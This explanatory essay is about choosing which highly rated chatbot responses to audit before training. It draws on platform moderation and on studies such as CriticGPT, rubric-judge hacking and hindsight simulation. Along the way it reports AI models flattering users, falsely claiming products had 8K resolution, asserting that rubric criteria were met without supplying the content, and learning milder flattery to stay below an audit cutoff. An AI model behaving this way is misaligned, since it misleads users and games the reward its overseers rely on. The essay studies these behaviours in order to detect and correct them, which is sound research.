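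Facebook was already testing something similar, which it called a viral content review system. *Facebook's new tool to stop fake news is a game changer* (Roberts, 2020) describes the system's first prominent use, in October 2020, when Facebook limited the spread of a story about Joe Biden's son Hunter while fact-checkers looked into it. Roberts thought the story was probably fake, but in 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Congress that it had not been Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it. Facebook would not tell Roberts how often it used the system, or why the system had not slowed four false election stories, one of which had nearly 3 million views.

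A later policy from Meta, Facebook's parent company, comes even closer to the proposal. In a version from early 2025, the company says it may temporarily limit posts that get "an unexpectedly high distribution", especially outside the poster's own country. The limit lasts until the poster proves their identity or the company has checked the post against its rules. Unexpected popularity alone can therefore start a review, and a post that passes can presumably keep spreading.

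More often, popularity affects how soon someone reviews a post. Meta prioritizes posts for human review by how severe the possible harm is, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules. TikTok may send videos with many views to its moderators for another check. Neither company seems to have published how often these reviews find violations compared with reviews of ordinary posts, which would best show whether popularity is a useful trigger.

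*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) studied every post that adult US users shared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021, a period that included the 2020 election. About 12.1 million posts reached 100 reshares, and fact-checkers rated about 114,000 of these false. Reviewing every post that reached 100 reshares would therefore have turned up rated misinformation in about 1% of them. The true proportion of misinformation was probably higher, because fact-checkers never saw most of the posts.

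Within this group, the posts rated false averaged 682 reshares, compared with 919 for the whole group, so raising the threshold would not obviously have made the search more efficient. This is consistent with the finding in Facebook's internal memos, which Slashdot quotes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, that misinformation was "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Misinformation can be more common among shared posts than unshared ones without being even more common among the most-shared posts.

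The same study reports the only public figures on what happened while a circuit breaker was in use. Between July and December 2020, the number of posts rated false that reached 100 reshares fell by about 90%, while the number of all posts that did so fell by about 30%. But the circuit breaker was one of many emergency measures around the election, and the number of widely shared false posts had been falling since the summer. Meta did not give the academics on the team the further details of the measures they asked for, so nobody outside the company can say how much the circuit breaker contributed.

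Other evidence suggests that slowing popular posts reduces engagement. In another experiment during the 2020 election, researchers removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, those people saw substantially less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also clicked and reacted less. The experiment removed good reshares along with bad ones, as a penalty on everything popular would, so engagement would probably fall less under a review that lets good posts through.

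Zuckerberg's 2018 note says that Facebook's review teams made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. At two million reviews a day, an error rate of one in ten would mean 200,000 wrong decisions daily. Meta has since begun to give more of this work to advanced AI models. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* says the models could wrongly remove fewer posts and cover more than people could, but calls for independent oversight of how they make decisions.

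### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a system on X, changes how approval counts instead of checking popular items afterwards. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note widely only if people who have tended to disagree in past ratings agree that it is helpful. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its US fact-checkers with a similar system (Hendrix, 2025).

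The core of X's method is a model that predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model infers viewpoints from the ratings alone by finding the numbers that best reproduce those ratings, so raters who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoints. When a rater's and a note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and explains part of the approval. The method penalizes large helpfulness values more than large viewpoint values, so a note's helpfulness value mainly reflects approval that shared views cannot explain. X uses this value to decide whether to show the note.

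Suppose 200 raters lean one way and 100 the other. One note pleases 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, while another pleases 60% of each. The partisan note has higher raw approval, at 63% to 60%. But if the two groups count equally, its approval falls to 50% and the other note ranks higher. X's model has roughly this effect without using labels for which group each rater belongs to.

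Used on preference data, this method could discount answers that appeal only to people who already share their view. A bias toward such content remained when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted. The method would be less effective against falsehoods that persuade people of every viewpoint, and it could also hold back a true answer that one side refuses to accept. It needs many ratings of the same item from people who have rated other items in common, whereas a heart in a private chat comes from the only person who saw the response. A second rating from someone with no stake in the answer might be enough to detect personal flattery.

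### How feeds differ from training

A feed chooses among posts that people have already made, so demoting one post doesn't change the others. Training changes the model, so rewarding one flattering review can lead to flattery in many later conversations. Feeds do affect what people produce, but more slowly. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that in January 2018 Facebook told its product managers to change their goal from showing people relevant posts to increasing contact between friends and relatives. Some European political parties later told the company that the new ranking had led them to shift their policy positions, according to Slashdot's summary of the report. Those parties had to notice what the ranking favoured and decide to follow it, whereas a chatbot in training adjusts to its reward automatically. A fault in popular responses therefore probably matters more than the same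 fault in popular posts.

Platforms can also see what people do next, an advantage that most AI developers lack. Facebook could tell that clickbait had disappointed people because they came straight back to Facebook. A paid annotator who compares two answers moves on to the next pair, so the developer has to pay for a second opinion to find out whether the preferred answer was right. Chatbot companies can follow their own users over time, but they learn only about the faults that users notice.

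Developers have more time to review a highly rated response than platforms have to review a popular post. González-Bailón and colleagues found that widely shared posts grew most in their first 24 hours, so a careful review can finish after most of the spread has happened, while a quick one is more likely to be wrong. A response waiting to enter a training set doesn't spread during review. An auditor could spend a week checking its sources and consulting an expert without delaying the user, who already has the answer.

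Mistaken flags are easier to overlook in training, however. When Facebook wrongly limits a post, the publisher can see its audience fall and complain, and Facebook said in 2018 that its new appeals process had already corrected a significant number of errors. Nobody appeals when a good chatbot response wrongly loses its reward, so a developer would learn of the mistake only by rechecking some of the responses that failed the audit.

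## Choosing which responses to flag

A developer who can audit only a small share of rated responses needs a rule, or trigger, for choosing them. The trigger can use anything on record about a response, including its text and prompt, its approval score, the scores of other responses to the same prompt, its subject, and who rated it and when. The simplest trigger outputs yes or no, but a ranking is more useful because auditors can work down it until the budget runs out.

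A trigger can miss a defective response or flag a sound one, and it can get worse during training without anyone noticing. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as training changes the responses. Late in training, the responses to a prompt can also become so alike that the reward model gives them nearly identical scores, so a rule that picks the top one chooses almost at random.

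Their remedy relies on top scores even more. They update part of the reward model throughout training, using pairs of the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses to each prompt, because they consider these labels the most reliable. If the highest-scored responses were flattering, each update would reinforce the preference for flattery.

| What the rule flags | What it requires | Main weakness |
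|---|---|---|
| Approval above a cutoff | Approval scores | Flags excellent responses along with flattering ones |
| A large margin over the rejected response | Pairs of responses | A terrible alternative also produces a large margin |
| Approval well above what quality predicts | An independent quality estimate | Flags good responses that the estimate undervalues |
| High scores on which reward models disagree | Several reward models | Misses errors that the models share |
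| Praise, or agreement with a doubtful claim | A grader for each feature | Misses faults that nobody listed |
| High-risk subjects | A subject classifier | Misses faults in all other subjects |

### Cutoffs and margins

Flagging every response above a fixed raw score takes almost no work, but a reward model's scores aren't directly comparable across prompts, because only the differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. A cutoff of 4 might therefore flag every birthday poem and no business advice. One way to avoid this is to compare each response with others to the same prompt and flag those that score more than two standard deviations above the prompt's average.

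Flagging responses by their margin over the rejected response also avoids the problem, but the margin depends on how bad the rejected response was. Either review of the houseplant plan would beat a reply in the wrong language by a wide margin. Two equally flattering reviews would have almost no margin between them, so the rule would flag neither. The rule also doesn't work for heart reactions, which come without a rejected response.

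Large margins matter when the data will train a reward model. Each pair is weighted in training by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to the rater's choice. If p is 95%, keeping the label gives the pair a weight of 0.05, while reversing it gives a weight of 0.95 in the other direction. Correcting a label therefore changes the reward model more when the model has confidently learned the mistake than when the pair is a close call.

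### Approval that quality does not explain

A gap-based trigger compares a response's approval with the approval that responses of similar quality usually get:

gap = approval score − usual approval at that estimated quality

Suppose an AI model with a calculator rates the flattering houseplant review 2 out of 10 for soundness, and responses with that rating usually have an approval score of 1. The review's approval score is 3, so its gap is 2. The answer "Yes, $7 a box before advertising" also has an approval score of 3, but the model rates it 9 for soundness, and 3 is the usual approval score for responses with that rating. Its gap is zero, so the trigger would flag only the review.

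The weak point is the quality estimate, because a large gap between approval and the estimate can also mean that the estimate is too low. Suppose approval and the estimate each equal true quality plus an independent error, and both errors follow bell curves of the same width. When the gap is 4 points, raters have then overrated the response by only 2 points on average, and the estimate is 2 points too low. If the estimate's errors are twice as wide, raters have overrated the response by just 0.8 points on average. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a related result in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. When researchers measure several judges against a noisy quality estimate, the noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

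They propose using two quality estimates whose errors are unrelated, ideally from different kinds of source, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge. A trigger could require a large gap on both estimates. But good pairs of estimates may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two AI judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Advice and business plans are open-ended, so the estimates may be least dependable where flattery is the main worry. In mathematics, a developer can often check the answer directly, so needs a trigger less.

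### Disagreement among reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and flag responses whose average score is high but whose individual scores differ widely. The reasoning is that optimization exploits the quirks of particular reward models. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a language model trained against the average of several reward models quickly finds responses that some of them, but not all, score too highly.

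In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored above average and another scored as low as possible. Four human annotators then compared about 50 of these responses per reward model with ordinary ones. The annotators judged the ordinary response better in 100% of pairs for one leading reward model, 83% for a second and 79% for a third. One reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

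Disagreement was informative only when it was extreme. In a test that used a larger reward model as the standard of quality, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for deliberately deceptive ones. A trigger based on disagreement should therefore ignore small disagreements. The same pattern may help explain why Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no significant improvement on real human data from using disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next.

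Bukharin and colleagues kept responses with unusually high disagreement and, without auditing them, labelled each one as worse than an ordinary response. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. With the retrained reward model, the language model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The whole process took about three times as much computing as standard training. Assuming that every flagged response is bad is reasonable when the flagged responses are gibberish, but with praise it would also penalize praise that is deserved.

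Disagreement is also a poor way to find flattery if all the reward models learned to reward it from similar data. Suppose each of four reward models adds 2 points to flattering responses. Their scores would agree perfectly and would be the same as if those responses really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that these cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. In one of their tests, averaging four AI judges reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. That figure may be too low, because they measured the errors against another AI judge, whose own noise would make the errors look more alike.

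### Pleasing features and risky subjects

A feature-based trigger flags responses with features that might lead people to overrate them. Graders already exist for two such features, excessive praise and agreement with invalid claims. Graders for agreement with invalid claims flagged at least 31% of responses in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, so they are not selective enough to use alone. A developer could rank the flagged responses by approval and audit those at the top. Developers can also measure simpler features that Huang and colleagues list as common targets of reward hacking, such as length, formatting and emojis, but a sound answer may also be long and have headings.

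The subject of a conversation can also be a warning sign. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported the high sycophancy rates that Willison quoted, 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model then judged whether Claude had pushed back when appropriate, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoken frankly.

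Anthropic worked on relationship conversations first because they were so common, although spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations and had a 25% sycophancy rate, so they accounted for about a third of all sycophantic guidance conversations. The researchers also found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user did not. A trigger could therefore flag responses that change position after an objection that added no new facts.

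Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship conversations for training its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, though other changes between the models may have contributed. The study relied on AI graders, with people checking only a small subset, and it did not report whether users liked the sycophantic responses more. It supports auditing responses by subject, whether or not they have high approval.

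### What 5,000 audits would find

Suppose that 8,000 of 100,000 rated responses (8%) have a missed defect, and that the developer can audit 5,000 responses. The rates in the table are assumed rather than measured, and the example also assumes that the audit catches every defect.

| How the developer chooses 5,000 responses | Assumed defect rate among them | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8% | 400 |
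| Highest raw scores, if defects are more common there | 12% | 600 |
| Highest raw scores, if defects are rarer there | 4% | 200 |
| Largest gaps between approval and estimated quality | 30% | 1,500 |

The raw-score trigger can therefore do better or worse than random selection, depending on a defect rate that has not been measured. Even the gap-based trigger leaves 6,500 defects in the data.

Anthropic's figures give a rough estimate of how many responses a subject-based trigger would flag. In about 6% of the conversations Anthropic sampled, people asked for personal guidance, and 12% of those conversations were about relationships. If rated responses followed the same pattern, 100,000 of them would include about 720 on relationships, of which about 180 would be sycophantic. Auditing all 720 would be efficient but would leave most of the budget for other rules.

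These counts treat every defect as equally damaging, although training gives high-scored responses much more weight. A better ranking takes both into account:

priority = probability of a defect × weight in training

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each response's training weight is proportional to e^(βr), as in the earlier examples. Of the top 5% of responses, 4% are defective. The gap-based trigger flags 5,000 responses that all score about 1, and 30% of them are defective. The remaining 6,300 defects are spread evenly among the other responses. The last three columns of the table show the share of all training weight carried by the defective responses each audit finds.

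| β | Weight on the top 5% | Random audit | Raw-score trigger | Gap-based trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 26% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 64% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 1.5% |

At a 4% defect rate, the raw-score trigger is still better than a random audit once the top 5% of responses carry more than about 10% of the weight. Defects are half as common among those responses as in the data overall, but each one then counts at least twice as much. At β = 2, the raw-score trigger removes more bad influence than the gap-based trigger, even though it finds 200 defects and the gap-based trigger finds 1,500.

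A developer can rank by priority instead of choosing between the two lists. At β = 1, a response that scores 3 and has a 4% chance of a defect has almost the same priority as one that scores 1 and has a 30% chance. Because some defects do more harm than others, the developer could also multiply the priority by a measure of severity. Calculating the priority requires an estimate of how likely each response is to be defective, which has to come from earlier audits.

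### Why some audits should be random

If auditors see only flagged responses, the developer can't tell whether the trigger works. A defect rate of 12% among flagged responses is encouraging if the overall rate is 8%, but a sign of failure if the overall rate is 15%. Auditing a random sample of all responses gives the overall rate. It can also reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, and show when a trigger has stopped working because the model has changed.

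In the example, if the developer set aside 500 of the 5,000 audits for a random sample, those 500 would find about 40 defects. The other 4,500, chosen by the gap-based trigger, would find 1,350. The total of 1,390 is 110 fewer than if the trigger chose all 5,000, but the random sample would show that the overall defect rate is probably between about 6% and 10%. A sample of 100 would be too small, because it would give a range of about 3% to 13%.

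Auditing the same number of randomly chosen responses from each tenth of the approval scores would also show whether missed defects are more common among the best-liked responses. Auditors should not know which responses the trigger flagged, because they may look harder for faults in those.

### When raters agree

A persuasive falsehood can fool many raters at once, so exempting responses that nearly all raters liked from extra scrutiny would be safe only if raters made mistakes independently. If each of ten raters independently had a 30% chance of wrongly approving a response, nine or more would do so only about once in 7,000 times. But if the response contains a falsehood persuasive enough to fool 90% of people, nine or more of the ten will approve it about 74% of the time.

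Shared working conditions could also lead raters to make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. They present this as a hypothesis, with an audit framework and a planned pilot study but no results yet. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and little is known about strain among people who compare chatbot responses.

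They use a standard formula from survey statistics to show how much correlation could matter. If raters work in groups of n, and the correlation between judgments within a group is ρ, then

effective number of raters = actual number / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation is illustrative, because nobody has measured it for this kind of work.

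Adding raters doesn't remove a bias that pushes them all the same way, even if their judgments are otherwise independent. In another illustrative case, strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points. The average then shifts from 50% to 53%, however many raters there are. More raters only make the estimate of the biased preference more precise. Strong optimization can amplify this small shift.

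A single rater's consistency is not enough reason to leave a response unflagged. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters can understand a word such as "helpful" in different ways. A rater who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" would pass a consistency test even if the developer meant something else.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for signs of strain in records that some developers already keep, such as session lengths and the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen. A trigger for extra scrutiny could use the same records. If raters' preference for validating responses grew during long sessions on distressing subjects, the developer could audit judgments from late in those sessions more often, even where raters agreed.

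### Staying under the cutoff

A fixed cutoff can teach a model to flatter more mildly. Suppose a score above 4 triggers an audit. Obvious flattery scores 5, fails the audit and gets a reward of 1. Mild flattery scores 3.9, isn't audited and keeps its 3.9, while an honest correction scores 3. Training will then favour mild flattery over correction. This can happen even if the model doesn't know the cutoff exists, because training makes it more likely to write whatever gets the most reward. Training doesn't push sound responses below the cutoff in the same way, since those that score 5 and pass the audit keep their 5.

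Auditing some responses below the cutoff would weaken the incentive. If the reward for mild flattery also fell to 1 when an audit caught it, its average reward would drop below that of the correction once auditors checked more than 31% of responses in this range, which could require many audits. Reducing the reward for caught flattery to −5 would lower the necessary share to about 10%, but it would also increase the penalty for each wrongly flagged response.

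A cutoff that moves with the scores is harder to avoid than a fixed one. If the developer always audits the top 5% of responses and the model stops writing responses that score 5, those that score 3.9 may enter the top 5%. The developer could also make the chance of an audit rise gradually with the score, so that no single score separates safe responses from suspect ones.

Human raters could also lower their ratings to stay under a cutoff. A paid rater who learns that giving 5 out of 5 leads to a recheck, and that failed rechecks count against them, has a reason to give 4 instead. The trigger would then miss responses that the rater liked very much, and the data would no longer distinguish good answers from excellent ones. Keeping the cutoff private would help. Rechecking some low ratings would also help, because raters couldn't then avoid checks by giving lower marks.

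### Unexpectedly good results for a whole model

The same reasoning applies to a new version of a model. Companies that run many A/B tests already treat an unusually good result as a reason to look for a mistake. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) call this Twyman's law in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong!"

They use Bayes' rule to explain the law, showing that an apparent success is more likely to be a mistake when real successes are rarer. Suppose 1 change in 500 is a breakthrough, and a test detects 80% of breakthroughs but also gives a positive result for 5% of other changes. Out of 10,000 changes, the test would flag 16 breakthroughs and 499 other changes, so only about 3% of the positive results would be real. If a third of all changes were breakthroughs, 89% of the positive results would be real.

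*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor results. The number of different searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results had become less useful. Both figures were accurate, but neither measured whether people had found what they were looking for. The researchers recommended measuring how often people came back, reasoning that satisfied users return more, though that measure would not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery.

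A surprising result can also be real. In the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a 2012 test of longer headlines for Bing's advertisements. Within hours, revenue was high enough to set off an automatic alert, which usually means a serious bug, such as charging advertisers twice. The engineers found no bug, and repeated tests confirmed a 12% rise in revenue, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. If Microsoft had rejected every result that set off the alert, it would have lost one of its most profitable changes.

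An AI developer could base a similar alert on past updates. For example, if most updates had changed the share of thumbs-up ratings by less than half a percentage point, a rise of 4 points would justify delaying the release for an audit. Auditors could start with the kinds of conversation where ratings had risen most, and compare the old and new versions' answers to the same prompts.

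## Rechecking flagged responses and using the result in training

Once a response is flagged, someone has to judge it again. A second rater with the same few minutes and tools would probably miss the same faults, so the auditor needs an advantage over the original rater. That could be more time, relevant expertise, a way to test the answer, distance from the user, or knowledge of what happened when the user acted on the advice. The developer then has to decide how the auditor's judgment should affect training.

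### What a second look finds

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI compared rechecks with and without AI help on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When a second contractor rated such answers without help, the rating was substantially lower only 6% of the time. The researchers also had an AI critic, CriticGPT, review a large number of these answers. When it reported a problem, a contractor read the critique and looked at the answer again. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating.

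The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT had criticized, so the rate among all "flawless" answers could be much lower. If it had criticized a third of them, for example, the confirmed problems would amount to 8% of the total. The rate may have risen from 6% to 24% because CriticGPT picked out the worse answers, because its critiques helped contractors see faults, or because some contractors accepted criticism that was wrong.

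This comes close to the proposal, with a top rating and a critical report together triggering the recheck. The researchers found missed defects in top-rated data, but they did not run the same check on answers with middling ratings, so they can't tell whether top-rated data contains more of them. They also found that auditors could use their time better by starting with the answers whose critiques a reward model scored highest, since those were more likely to have a real problem.

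### How CriticGPT learned to find bugs

CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained mainly to critique computer code. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. This was easier because they knew what a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and optimized CriticGPT against it.

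In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so files in a folder named "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT flagged this flaw and a much less serious issue, that the program opened files only for reading.

For code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. At that pace, 5,000 audits would take more than 4,000 hours. The researchers attribute the reviewers' weaker results mostly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries and to the difficulty of the tasks.

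The original rater had already noticed and marked down the naturally occurring bugs, so they are an imperfect test of whether critiques catch defects that raters miss. Contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, which were harder for people to spot.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs far more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone, and other contractors preferred these joint critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announces plans to use such critics when labelling training data and acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about an invented problem.

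An early critic made no significant difference when contractors judged hard competition programming problems. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions and could not run the code. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to find plausible wrong ones, while the critic had only one attempt at each. The researchers also never trained a chatbot on the improved labels, so they assumed, without testing, that catching more bugs leads to a better model.

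### AI auditors in 2025 and 2026

Later AI reviewers could test answers as well as read them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole code repository and run the code. With these tools, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. When it commented, the author changed the code 52.7% of the time, though an author can act on a bad comment or ignore a good one.

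Trębacz and colleagues judge whether a comment is worth making by its expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves 30 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. On average, a comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 9 minutes, while one with a 20% chance loses 7. One argument is that checks used in training can be more sensitive than this calculation suggests, because no developer has to read every false alarm. That reasoning suits an initial screen, but if the check's verdict directly removes a response's reward, each false alarm teaches the model something wrong.

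The same model reviewed the code and wrote much of it. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing time, it lost accuracy faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. They watch for signs that the model has learned to get around its own checks, but say they have no clean way to measure this.

Outside programming, developers increasingly use AI judges with rubrics. These judges can be easy to fool with a trick their instructions don't mention. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model learned to state that its science answers met the criteria without supplying the required content. A search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for such statements alone, and the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For another model, the search flagged 1.7% of responses,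 and regrading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Regrading therefore required knowing about the fault, but not a better judge. The researchers used the regrading to measure the problem and did not use it in training.

The auditor can also be a stronger model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family regrades responses every 20 training steps. The researchers count the criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects, which gives a running estimate of missed defects. They caution that the stronger judge can also be wrong.

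A better judge does not help if the rubric omits important criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a judge using a rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without one preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on points a response had to mention. Training made responses more complete but much wordier and somewhat less accurate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this hacking the rubric rather than the judge. An auditor should therefore also judge the response as a whole, since rechecking it against the same rubric would miss the same problems.

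### An auditor who did not write the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, which they call author-coupled labelling. Every heart in a private chat is author-coupled. An audit can add an independent judgment for the responses where it matters most, without the expense of having strangers rate everything. But it would remove only part of the bias. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters may also favour a response because it feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even when they disagree with the user. Strangers can do this too, and they can share the user's misconception if it is a common one.

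Researchers could test the conjecture directly by having both prompt writers and strangers judge the same pairs of responses, where one response agrees with a mistake in the prompt and the other corrects it. If the conjecture is right, the prompt writers would choose agreement more often than the strangers.

### Judging advice after its consequences are known

Knowing how the advice turned out helps an auditor in a way that careful reading cannot. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see a table of products and their features, while the customer had to ask about them. In one case the customer needed a television with 8K resolution and none was available, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the televisions had 8K.

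Their alternative, hindsight simulation, delays the rating. A language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, and sees a simulation of whether the product meets the customer's needs before choosing the better of two conversations. Under ordinary feedback, a chatbot can raise its rating by making the customer too optimistic. The delay removes that incentive as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. For the houseplant plan, the simulation would have to use the price and costs and ignore the review's enthusiasm.

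The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the two chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The researchers scored each decision 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for buying something suitable at the lowest price.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
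|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned the outcome, so a trigger based on immediate ratings would not have singled out the misleading chatbot. For that chatbot, customers' immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with the value of their decisions, so a high rating was not a reliable sign of either a good or a bad decision.

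Shopping suits this method because a product either has the required feature or lacks it. Simulating how a friend would react to an angry message would be much less reliable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple prediction may be inadequate when events unfold over a long time. Real outcomes would be better evidence, but most users never report them. Simulation might work best for auditing plans, purchases and other advice whose results follow from known facts.

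### Estimating the overall defect rate

An audit that concentrates on well-liked responses gives a distorted picture of the whole dataset. The developer can correct this by weighting each audited response by one over its chance of selection, a method called inverse-probability weighting:

estimated number of defects = sum of 1 / (selection probability) over the responses that fail

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 responses. The developer audits half of the 1,000 best-liked ones and 5% of the other 9,000.

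| Group | Selection probability | Audited | Failed | Weight of each failure | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-liked 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Other 9,000 | 0.05 | 450 | 18 | 20 | 360 |

Of the 950 audited responses, 78 (8.2%) failed. The weighted estimate is 480 defects in 10,000 responses, or 4.8%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 6%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 18 failures in the larger group of 9,000, since each represents 20 responses. If the developer had audited none of that group, no weighting could have recovered its defect rate.

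The same method can estimate defective responses' share of the training weight. If each of the best-liked responses carries 20 times the weight of each other response, defective responses make up about 9.5% of the total weight, twice their share of the dataset.

Auditors make mistakes, which also distort the estimate. If they catch 80% of defects and wrongly fail 2% of sound responses, then

true rate = (estimated rate − 2%) / (80% − 2%)

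which turns 4.8% into 3.6%. The developer can estimate the 80% by planting known defects among the audited responses, much as OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs. Planted defects may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, however. To estimate the 2%, the developer needs a set of responses that experts have already confirmed as sound.

### What can follow from an audit

A developer can change the training data, the reward or the criteria behind the reward, and the choice affects sound responses as well as faulty ones.

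| Action | A response that fails | A response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel it | Gets a corrected preference or score | Keeps its original label |
| Remove it | Leaves the training data | Stays in the data |
| Flatten high rewards | Loses most of its advantage | Also loses most of its advantage, unless the developer restores it |
| Subtract an agreement penalty | Loses reward for endorsing a false claim | Loses nothing |
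| Count delight only with helpfulness | Gets no reward for delight | Gets the full reward for both |
| Sharpen the criteria | Gets a new score under the revised criteria | Also gets a new score |

### Relabelling and removal

For a preference pair, relabelling means reversing the choice when the rejected response turns out to be better. The auditor has to check both responses, because a flattering review may have beaten one that was equally bad, and a tie would then be a more accurate label than a reversal. Training on the corrected pair helps the reward model score similar responses that nobody has audited.

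The developer need not correct many pairs. In 100,000 pairs with the rates that Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader found in Chatbot Arena, only the preferred response would agree inappropriately in about 10,900 pairs, and only the rejected response would in about 8,800. If the developer reversed the preference in 1,050 of the first group, the data would show no overall preference for or against inappropriate agreement. Reversing about 7,000 would make the response without this fault win in four out of five of these pairs. These figures assume that the audit finds the right pairs and makes no mistakes.

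Removing a pair has a weaker effect than reversing it, because a reversal takes a win from one side and gives it to the other. It would take 2,100 removals to even out the same preference, and a mistaken reversal does about twice as much harm as a mistaken removal. Removal is therefore a sensible choice when the auditor doubts the original label but is not sure enough to reverse it. However, removal changes the mix of the data. If most of the failed responses concern relationships, the model will have fewer examples of how to discuss relationships well.

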